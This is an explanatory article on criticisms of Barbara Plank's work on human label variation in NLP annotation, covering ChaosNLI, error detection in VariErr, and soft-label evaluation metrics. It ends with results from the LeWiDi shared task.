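# Criticisms and open problems of Barbara Plank's work on human label variation

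## What does Plank propose, and when is one consistent label still needed?

When several people label the same sentence, image or chatbot answer, they often choose different labels, and more than one can be reasonable. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist at LMU Munich, named this "human label variation". Her field, natural language processing (NLP), builds software that handles human language, and much of it learns from examples that people have labelled. She argues that researchers should keep the variation in their data, train on it and evaluate against it. The main objection is that many uses of labelled data need one consistent answer per item. Most people who raise this objection are responding to the general approach and do not name Plank, though a few do.

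### One item, a hundred annotators

A dataset usually stores one label per item, the gold label, which later users treat as correct. Its builders choose that label by aggregation, which means they ask several people, called annotators, to label the item and keep the most frequent answer. Natural language inference (NLI) is a useful example of what aggregation removes. In NLI, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

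One item in MNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, has the premise that technological advances "generally come in waves" that reach a peak and later die down. The hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves". Of the five original annotators, three chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction, so the gold label is entailment. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave the item to 100 new annotators as part of ChaosNLI, a collection of 464,500 labels. Of these annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and 1 contradiction. These shares are the item's label distribution. Entailment was still the majority label, but neutral was far more common than contradiction, whereas the two had been tied among the original five annotators.

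Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, attribute the disagreement to word meaning, because readers differ over whether a statement about technological advances also applies to electronics. The word "generally" also allows exceptions, and electronics could be one, so answering "neutral" for that reason is not a mistake.

However, ChaosNLI overrepresents contested items, because Nie and colleagues took only the items from MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 32% of the chosen MNLI items, or about 5% of the full set they were drawn from. In a pilot on 100 SNLI items where all five original annotators had agreed, the new labels varied much less, with an average entropy of 0.31, against 0.80 for the contested SNLI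 items (entropy is zero when everyone gives the same label).

### The 2022 position paper

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, defines the term as plausible variation in annotation. She avoids the older word "disagreement" because it implies that the differing views cannot all be valid. The definition excludes annotation errors, such as those caused by inattention. Plank assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment and still differ, because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, they hold different opinions or several answers are correct. She deliberately keeps the definition broad to give one name to things that separate research communities had been studying under many names. As a result, the same term covers both uncertainty about a word's meaning and a dispute over whether a comment is toxic, which causes problems later.

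Plank writes that a single ground truth makes sense where people highly agree. Her examples are whether an image contains a bird, whether "learn" is a verb and what the capital of Italy is. She does not say how much agreement is enough. Jiang and de Marneffe use 80% as a working threshold for treating an item as having one true label, and the electronics item, with 82 votes, is just above it. It is also not always obvious in advance which questions people will agree on. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an image-labelling study in which annotators disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

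In Plank's account, researchers either resolve label variation or embrace it. Those who resolve it aggregate the labels or filter out the items on which people agree least. Plank objects that aggregation allows only one answer even where several are right, and that filtering wastes data and can make the trained model worse. Researchers who embrace the variation train on the separate labels directly, or keep the gold label and add the variation as extra information. Plank and colleagues had tried adding variation to the gold label in 2014 on part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. They used annotators' confusions to weight the penalties for a model's mistakes, and performance improved.

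Plank therefore asks dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, if only for part of the data, and to document how they collected them. She also asks for whatever background they can responsibly share, including how long each annotator took. She wants a broad comparison of modeling methods across tasks, because the groups working on subjective tasks, NLI and computer vision had little contact with one another. She objects that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still scored the results against gold labels, and she wants researchers to score models against the label distribution too.

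Plank acknowledged that the evidence was thin. Training directly on separate labels had so far shown more promise for images than for language. She called the idea that richer labels might let researchers manage with fewer items a "hypothesis".

### From useful signal to end in itself

In the 2022 paper, Plank argues mostly that variation is useful, because it carries information and discarding it may hold the field back. In 2025, in *Human-centered LLMs for Inclusive Language Technology*, she linked it to pluralistic alignment, the view that AI systems should represent a range of human perspectives rather than one normative idea of correctness. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go much further in *Position*, arguing that researchers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a major NLP venue, in July 2026.

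Xu and colleagues divide the history of NLP into stages. Before the 1990s, experts labelled narrow tasks that supposedly had one solution, and differing labels counted as noise. The web brought crowdsourcing and tasks such as hate speech detection, and some researchers began to treat variation as a signal that could improve models. Since ChatGPT, they argue, systems have had such wide social effects that human pluralism has to become a design principle. Their main concern is preference data, the human judgments of which model answer is better that developers use to train language models after the initial training. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two such datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. In one example, about recipes for blue cocktails, one annotator preferred a bare list and the other preferred an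 answer with a friendly introduction.

The change in justification affects what evidence is relevant. If variation is worth keeping because it improves models, researchers can test that claim by comparing a model trained with the variation to one trained without it. If variation has value in itself, benchmark results neither support nor undermine the claim, and it needs a moral defence.

The paper gives only the start of a defence of variation as an end in itself. Many of its reasons concern consequences. Language models can shape users' political beliefs, and training on aggregated preferences rewards a model for sounding decisive even where people are split. Those are good reasons to keep variation, but they treat it as a means. A fuller defence would probably start from the people who give the labels. Annotators, or the groups they represent, may have a claim to be heard about systems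 that affect them, and discarding their answers may wrong them even when the model scores no worse. Xu and colleagues come close to this argument when they describe variation as an embodiment of human pluralism, but they do not develop it.

Such a defence would also cover less than Plank's definition does. Another ChaosNLI item has the premise "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?" One annotator chose entailment, 59 chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the task doesn't define the difference between neutral and contradictory when both sentences are questions. The split doesn't seem to reflect anyone's values, and one more sentence in the instructions might remove most of it. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2026 paper on political perspectives, makes a distinction that would help, between disagreement that better design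 can reduce and irreducible disagreement that follows annotators' identities.

An annotator's identity alone cannot determine which variation to preserve, though. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, report earlier findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. That variation is systematic and presumably sincere, but few people would want a moderation system to preserve it for its own sake. Anyone who argues that variation has intrinsic value therefore has to specify which variation they mean, which Xu and colleagues do not do.

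Valette (2024) criticises Plank by name in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, an attack on perspectivism, the wider movement that treats annotators' differing viewpoints as information. He lists her 2022 paper among those that treat truth as relative, and argues that the movement mistakes sincerity for truth. That charge goes too far against Plank's paper, which keeps a single truth for some questions and excludes errors. His stronger objection is that annotation is often tedious and badly paid, and that variation can result from arduous working conditions. There is no obvious reason to preserve a label that a tired person gave in a hurry.

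### The case for one consistent label

Part of the case for consistent labels is that data for an empirical science should be reliable, meaning that a second team with the same items and instructions would get roughly the same labels. Plank acknowledges this requirement and asks which standard the labels are meant to follow. That is a fair question, but without any standard, researchers cannot tell a careful annotator from a careless one. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, expect it to see limited use until researchers can check quality without discarding disagreement.

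ChaosNLI was built to record variation, but it still depended on a core of items with one right answer. Nie and colleagues could not use agreement to screen their workers, so they tested everyone on a set of items that more than 95% of 50 annotators had labeled the same way. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed the entry test, and the team blocked 14% for low accuracy during training or later.

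In other tasks, the annotator's own opinion is irrelevant. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which encourages subjectivity and works like a survey of beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which requires annotators to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Under the prescriptive approach, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

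They also had 60 annotators, split randomly into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group went by personal feeling, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group got only a short definition of hate speech. The table gives the share of matching labels and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

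| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

This evidence suggests that the amount of variation depends heavily on what annotators are asked to do, not only on the posts. The control group matters most here, because giving it a brief definition did not raise agreement. However, the experiment was small and used only two labels, and high agreement does not mean the guidelines are right. Röttger and colleagues also warn that choosing one belief to encode can exclude marginalised people who have no part in the choice.

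Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco AI Defense, cite Plank but take the opposing view in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They argue that when a definition is detailed enough, any remaining disagreement reveals gaps in the specification, not legitimate variation. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, and large language models read the whole document and apply it to each conversation. In the best case, two models disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations under a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 under the long one, a 57-fold drop.

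Using the same document, three human annotators failed to reach a unanimous label on intent to commit non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. The gap was small on harassment, with 43 for the humans and 38 for the models.

These results support detailed rules where the user wants a rule, but they give less support to the stronger claim about gaps. When Berlin and Swanda audited a sample of the disagreements that remained among the leading models, most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and a human could settle the case only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. That looks much like what Plank calls plausible variation. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it appears, since models may share biases from similar training.

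Three other papers from 2026 divide in the same way. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* treats disagreement as a signal, as Plank does, but uses it to rewrite the label definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that even subject experts disagree when they apply written coding rules, and attributes this to shared difficulties with the texts and the rules. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, the researchers refined their guidelines on about 50 pilot items before five people labelled each item. All five labels differed from one another on only about 1% of items, and the remaining disagreement clustered in boundary cases. The researchers infer that unclear guidelines were not the cause. This inference is shaky, because a rule that fails to cover one boundary would also produce disagreement only at that boundary.

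Finally, some decisions must have one outcome. Jiang and de Marneffe, who take variation seriously, note that fact-checking systems often use NLI models, and a platform has to either take a statement down or leave it up. An 82/17/1 split between labels does not determine which it should do.

### Recording the dissent

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study from Plank's group that tries to separate errors from variation, states that consistent, high-quality data and room for variation are compatible goals. Clear instructions and training reduce mistakes, and researchers can still keep every label that has a valid reason behind it. This works as long as "consistent" means free of mistakes. But a company that enforces a policy also needs two moderators to reach the same result on the same post, so a second plausible answer is itself a problem. *Counting on Consensus*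 (2026) encourages researchers to report both how far annotators agree and how their labels spread, which is sound practice for either kind of project but does not determine which kind of consistency a project needs.

For decisions that allow only one outcome, Xu and colleagues use courts as a model. A court must issue one binding ruling, so when its judges cannot agree, the majority decides and the court formally records the dissenting opinions, which serve accountability and later legal reasoning. An AI system could likewise give one decision along with a justification and the divergent views.

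Much of the objectors' case still holds under the proposal. If the system follows the court's procedure, a majority still picks the outcome, so labels are aggregated at the point that matters most to the person affected. The record adds a chance to contest the decision, but courts have advantages here that annotation projects usually lack. Most annotators leave only a label, without the written reasons a judge gives. A judge's dissent also has readers who can act on it, such as a higher court. A platform that handles millions of posts would have to create such a reader, perhaps an appeals team, or the record would go unused. Xu and colleagues propose the idea without testing it.

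Neither reply covers who decides whether a task is a survey or the application of a rule. Röttger and colleagues leave the choice to the dataset's creators, who should base it on the intended use and state it openly. But datasets continue to be used beyond their intended purpose, and creators do not always choose. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues wanted the distribution of human opinions, a descriptive aim, but they told workers to pick the correct category and warned them that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy. The 17 people who answered "neutral" on the electronics item were therefore trying to find the right answer and had not been asked for their personal view. That makes their disagreement with the other 83 more striking, but it is still unclear whether they applied a vague rule differently or held a different opinion.

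The same question arises with preference data, where more is at stake. Xu and colleagues call these judgments inherently subjective, but a developer can write longer guidelines about what a good answer is. Annotators then apply the developer's view of helpfulness instead of their own, which reduces the variation defended in the paper before anyone has recorded it.

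## How can a legitimate difference be told from an error?

One of the 100 people who labelled the electronics item chose "contradiction". That person may have clicked the wrong button or had a reason, and the label alone doesn't show which. Plank's definition of human label variation excludes errors, so anyone who applies it needs some way to find them. Otherwise a team can describe its annotators' careless mistakes as variation, and nobody can show that it is wrong.

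Plank herself raises this objection to the general approach. In *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?* (2024), she listed separating errors from plausible variation among the field's open questions, and added that researchers had neither a theory nor workable procedures for doing so.

### Annotators judge their own labels

Her group's answer is VariErr NLI. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew 500 items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and had them annotated from scratch in two rounds. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. In the first round, they chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names,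 and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments in total.

A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it to that item approved their own explanation for it in the second round. An answer of "I don't know" does not count as approval.

Some errors are easy to recognise this way. In one item, the premise states that "they" made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". The item mentions no speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to a different item. All four judges, including the annotator who wrote the explanation, rejected it.

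The table shows what remained after each kind of check. Self-validation keeps an explanation if the annotator who wrote it approved it, and peer validation keeps it if at least two of the other three annotators did. The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

| | Before checking | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
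| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

These results support both parts of Plank's position. Errors were common, and much variation remained after annotators withdrew their own errors. However, the rise in agreement to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because peer validation removes explanations that other annotators reject, which almost automatically raises agreement.

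Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 37.6% of the items. That figure seems to include every item on which an annotator withdrew at least one explanation. Only 129 of the dataset's 878 labels (counting each label once per item) lost the support of every annotator who had chosen them, so at most 26% of items can contain an error under the study's definition.

### When authors and peers disagree

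In another item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only a lower limit, and everyone accepted their explanations. A third chose entailment, which everyone later rejected. The fourth chose contradiction and wrote that the context mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5.

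In the second round, the annotator who had chosen the contradiction label rejected it, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error by the study's definition but valid under peer validation. The first annotator was probably right to withdraw it, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. But the two peers had the same training and saw the same explanations, and they thought this one made sense. They may have made a mistake, or, since they were asked only whether the explanation made sense, they may have found it reasonable without agreeing with the label.

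The opposite case is more common for neutral labels. Peers rejected 118 explanations for "neutral", but the annotators who wrote them still stood by 92. Some of those 92 may be minority readings of the kind Plank wants to protect, and others may be mistakes that the annotators missed. Self-validation keeps all 92 and peer validation removes them all, so neither method separates the minority readings from the mistakes.

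Relying on peers is risky because the minority may be right. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines Arabic comments labelled for sexism. Nineteen of the comments the researchers examined made derogatory generalisations about women, but their majority label was "not sexist". One annotator had labelled 14 of them sexist, and a majority test would count all 14 of those labels as errors.

Another option is to compare annotators with their own group. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing groups to differ systematically, so it can filter out spam and keep the differences between groups. This helps when disagreement follows group lines, but it does less to protect the label of an annotator who notices something the rest of the group missed.

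Withdrawals are also hard to interpret. VariErr's annotators reviewed their own explanations alongside everyone else's, and someone who reads a good counterargument can notice a slip or give up a defensible reading. A future study could measure how often other people's reasons change annotators' minds by having them review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's.

The sample limits the results further. Four people with similar training may all miss the same mistake, so none of them would withdraw it. The items also came from a collection chosen because annotators disagreed on them, so the error rate does not carry over to ordinary datasets. Clearer items have less legitimate variation, so an unusual label on one is more likely to be an error.

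### Interpretation, habit and lapse

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research, which has long separated what people believe from what they happen to report. They write the answer that annotator *i* considers correct for item *j* as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The label that the annotator actually gives also depends on the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general tendencies and passing conditions such as tiredness. In these terms, legitimate variation is a difference in δ, and an error is a label that doesn't match the annotator's own μᵢⱼ.

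Chew and colleagues applied this framework to VariErr. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they defined it as a label that its annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagreed, as one would expect if the variation is legitimate. However, the study identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves, so part of both results may result from that method.

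Their analysis also reveals a weakness in VariErr's criterion. Whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and very little on the item. An annotator whose tendency to reject was one standard deviation above average had roughly three times the average odds of rejecting a label. This estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that the number of errors partly reflects how self-critical each person is. Peer validation doesn't avoid the problem, because the annotators differed almost as much in how strictly they judged other people's explanations.

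Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model of individual truths better than one of a single shared truth, but they call this evidence towards human label variation, not proof. Some pairs of annotators consistently approved each other's reasoning, which might reflect a shared legitimate interpretation or a shared shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. Because each annotator reviewed each explanation only once, the analysis also cannot separate a real change of mind from a lapse during the review.

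A study co-written by Plank provides better evidence that the differences are stable. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of the four VariErr annotators had written a given label and explanation, after removing as much of the item's content as they could. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

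The fact that individual annotators can be recognised counts strongly against the idea that their differences are random noise, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct. They are recognisable partly by their writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations and another used more words such as "might". Someone who misunderstood the instructions could also repeat the same mistake throughout and be just as easy to recognise.

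### Can software find the errors?

Two rounds of expert work are expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers compared each ranking with the labels that annotators had themselves withdrawn. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if all the errors come first. A random order scores 14.7, the percentage of labels that are errors.

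| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 17.6 |
| Datamaps, which tracks how confidently a small model learns each label | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 |
| Number of ChaosNLI annotators (out of 100) who chose the label | 32.5 |
| Number of VariErr annotators (out of four) who chose the label | 40.8 |
| Number of approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 |
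| VariErr label counts, with Datamaps breaking ties | 50.4 |

GPT-4 mostly failed to distinguish errors from legitimate differences. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors, and most of the rest were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. But even the other annotators' approvals scored only 46.5. Part of the difficulty may therefore be in predicting when a particular person will admit a mistake.

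The best automatic method for finding errors starts from how few people chose a label. That is awkward for Plank's programme, because legitimate minority views also produce rare labels. The method is useful for choosing which labels a human should check again, but using it to delete labels would bring back much of the majority rule that she objects to.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the human annotators with open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which wrote explanations for the labels and then judged those explanations. Before this check, the models had explained nearly every label on every item, whereas the human annotators had used 1.76 labels per item. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored highest, at 26.8. GPT-4 had scored 31.3, but it had judged explanations written by people, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. All of these models date from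 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors makes VariErr better training data. They trained two small models on its labels and measured how far the predictions were from the ChaosNLI label distributions on other items. When they removed the errors that the human annotators had identified, the distance grew from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models, although they had expected it to shrink.

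The labels that the annotators withdrew may still have been errors. Removing labels often leaves only one per item, which trains a model to make confident predictions, and these score worse when compared with the spread-out answers of 100 people. Those 100 people may also have made some of the same mistakes. But nobody has yet shown on this data that cleaning by VariErr's criterion helps a model predict human variation.

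Models can be more reliable when their confidence is high. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong, and that when a model was more than 95% confident in a different answer, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Removing every such label could still discard many sound ones.

People don't fully agree on what a bad label is either. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers reviewed 127 visual questions to separate apparent model errors from bad or ambiguous annotations. One judged 17 questions to have bad or ambiguous annotations, and another judged 26. This category also combines faulty labels with ambiguous questions, which Plank needs to tell apart.

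### Judging from the outside

Few datasets have a second round like VariErr's, so researchers usually have to infer why annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, did this for two preference datasets, in which annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs of model answers. They sorted the disagreements by cause and found that over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Length was the most common cause in both datasets.

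Xu and colleagues take this to mean that fewer than 25% of the disputes were pure annotation error, but the study doesn't support that reading. Its "errors" category covers faults in the models' answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The study has no category for careless choices by annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless choice would probably be counted under one of those headings.

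The same study contains better evidence that the disagreement has a pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers during the training of a chatbot, to predict a spread of scores instead of a single number. These models scored 0.58 to 0.65 at identifying strongly disputed pairs of answers, where 0.5 is chance. Standard reward models scored below 0.5. If the disputes were purely accidental, the models could not predict from the text which pairs would be disputed. But the effect is modest, and careless mistakes could also cluster on pairs that are hard to compare.

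Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, did include annotators' mistakes. The task is to decide how two neighbouring passages are connected when no word such as "because" marks the connection. They examined 300 labels, three for each of 100 items, and looked for a justification for each label that differed from the others.

| Assessment | Share of labels |
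|---|---|
| Matches at least one other annotator | 35% |
| Differs because the text is ambiguous | 31% |
| Differs because of complex sentences | 10% |
| Differs because of cues that some readers miss | 5% |
| Differs because of the task design | 8% |
| Annotation error | 11% |

Errors thus make up about a sixth of the labels that differed, but the share depends on what counts as an error. In one item that the researchers put under complex sentences, "after" connects two events within the second passage, but an annotator apparently took it to connect the two passages. Many people would call that a mistake. If all the labels in that category were errors, the share would rise to about a third. Yung and colleagues suspect that ambiguity blurs the boundary between variation and error in this task.

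In an appendix to their position paper, Xu and colleagues, including Plank, now accept that legitimate differences are still hard to separate reliably from errors. They write that annotators' reasons help to put a disagreement in context but do not fully solve the problem. Even if they specified which kinds of variation are valuable in themselves, they could not yet say with confidence which labels belong to those kinds.

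Dataset builders can at least make their decisions open to challenge. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark on word meanings for which models flagged suspicious labels and experts chose the final ones. The team also released every reviewer's choice and reasoning, so a later user who thinks the experts dismissed a valid reading can look up the case. Someone who wants to train a model on the full variation still has to decide which of the reviewers' choices to trust.

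## How should a model be scored when people disagree?

Researchers usually score a model by its accuracy, the share of items on which its top choice matches the majority label. On the electronics item, where 82 of 100 people chose entailment, a model that gives entailment a 51% probability and a model that gives it 100% both count as right. A model that prefers "neutral" counts as wrong, and it would lose just as much credit for choosing the minority label on an item where people split 51 to 49.

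Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that models with similar accuracy can differ in how closely they match the spread of human answers. They trained pairs of small classifiers on the same items, one on majority labels and the other on label distributions. The two were about equally accurate on ambiguous images (78.5% and 78.1%) and on the politeness of texts (both 52.0%), but the classifier trained on distributions came significantly closer to the human spread in both cases.

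### A perfect model that looks miscalibrated

Many researchers also measure calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Plank co-wrote the main criticism of this practice, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which points out that ECE treats the majority label as the only correct answer. Suppose people split 60/40 on every item and a model predicts exactly 60/40. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. The model could reduce that error only by giving the majority label a higher probability than the share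 of people who chose it.

They demonstrated the problem on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI with an "oracle" that predicts, for each label, the share of people who chose it. They compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a small language model, before and after temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same factor.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after scaling | Oracle |
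|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the human shares (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle has the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the three. Scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but barely moved its predictions towards the shares of people who chose each label. It left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched those shares almost exactly.

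The argument depends on what the probability means. If 60% is the chance that a randomly chosen person would answer "entailment", the oracle is perfect and ECE is the wrong test. If it is the chance that "entailment" is the majority label, the oracle is underconfident, because it is right every time. ECE is useful to someone who needs to know how often a system will match an official label, but the criticism holds for the question that interests Plank, which is how people's answers are spread. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also rejects ECE for tasks with human label variation.

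### Choosing a distance

The alternative is soft-label evaluation, which scores a model by how close its predicted distribution is to the distribution of human labels. Researchers must choose how to measure that closeness. Let pₖ be the share of people who chose label k and qₖ the probability the model assigns to k.

Cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, grows quickly when a model gives a very low probability to a label that people choose. Manhattan distance, Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, runs from 0 to 2. Wasserstein distance suits ordered labels such as ratings. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that is certain of 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a model that is certain of 6 has a distance of 5. Both have a Manhattan distance of 2.

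The choice can decide which model wins. The table compares two invented models on the electronics item, using natural logarithms. Lower scores are better.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human shares | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

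Model A scores better on Manhattan distance and model B on cross-entropy. Almost all of A's cross-entropy comes from "neutral", which 17% of people chose but A gives a probability of only 1%. Model B overstates the disagreement, but it would be more useful for finding contested items, because A predicts almost no disagreement on this one.

Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, argue against cross-entropy, which they find paradoxical. One of their complaints is that a perfect prediction scores 0.69 when people split 50/50 but 0.33 when they split 90/10. Another is that a larger mistake can get a better (lower) score than a smaller one. When people split 90/10, a prediction of 100/0 is off by 10 points and scores 2.76, while a prediction of 70/30 is off by 20 points and scores 0.44.

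Subtracting the score of a perfect prediction fixes the first complaint. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and ranks models in the same order. Whether the second complaint matters depends partly on what the score is for. A prediction of 100/0 gives no probability to a label that one person in ten chooses, and a researcher who cares about minority answers may want a heavy penalty for that. Strictly, the penalty is infinite, and the 2.76 depends on the tiny number that stands in for zero. Rizzi and colleagues require a fair metric to give a better score whenever the absolute difference is smaller. With two labels, Manhattan distance is twice that difference, so it necessarily meets this requirement.

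However, rescoring a 2023 competition with Manhattan distance instead of cross-entropy changed the rank of 79% of the teams, by about two places on average.

Rizzi and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance, or the similar Euclidean distance, only for tasks with two labels. With more labels, both can fail to favour the model that correctly predicts the most popular label. For human shares of (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the predictions (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8, although only the first has the right most popular label. They conclude that such tasks need a new metric. Their objection uses the majority label to test measures that were meant to replace it.

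Manhattan distance has another weakness, which matters more for Plank's programme. Suppose that 15% of people would choose a label and a dataset has four annotators per item. The chance that none of the four chooses the label is 0.85⁴, or 52%. A model that predicts the true 15% then differs from the observed share by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.150 for a model that predicts zero, so a model scores slightly better by ignoring the minority. With five annotators, the same happens for any label that fewer than about 13% of people would choose.

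Squared error doesn't have this fault. In the same example, predicting the true 15% gives an expected squared error of 0.032, while predicting zero gives 0.054. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses squared error partly because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, despite its oddities. Baan and colleagues describe their own distance, half the Manhattan distance, as a proper scoring rule too. That description does little harm with ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, but it is wrong for a dataset with four or five.

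### The 2025 shared task

The largest test of these methods is Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions that Plank has co-organised since 2021. The second edition, in 2023, used tasks with two labels and scored distributions by cross-entropy. The third switched to Manhattan distance for irony and NLI, and to Wasserstein distance for two datasets with rating scales (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

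They also added perspectivist evaluation, which scores a model on how well it predicts each annotator's own label. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. If Ann finds a reply ironic and Ben does not, a system that swaps their labels still predicts the distribution perfectly, even though it gets both annotators wrong.

Fifteen teams took part. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, and because the scales differ, scores can be compared only within a dataset.

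| Dataset | Labels | Distributions: best / baseline | Individuals: best / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | Yes or no | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | −5 to 5 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| NLI | One or more of three | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

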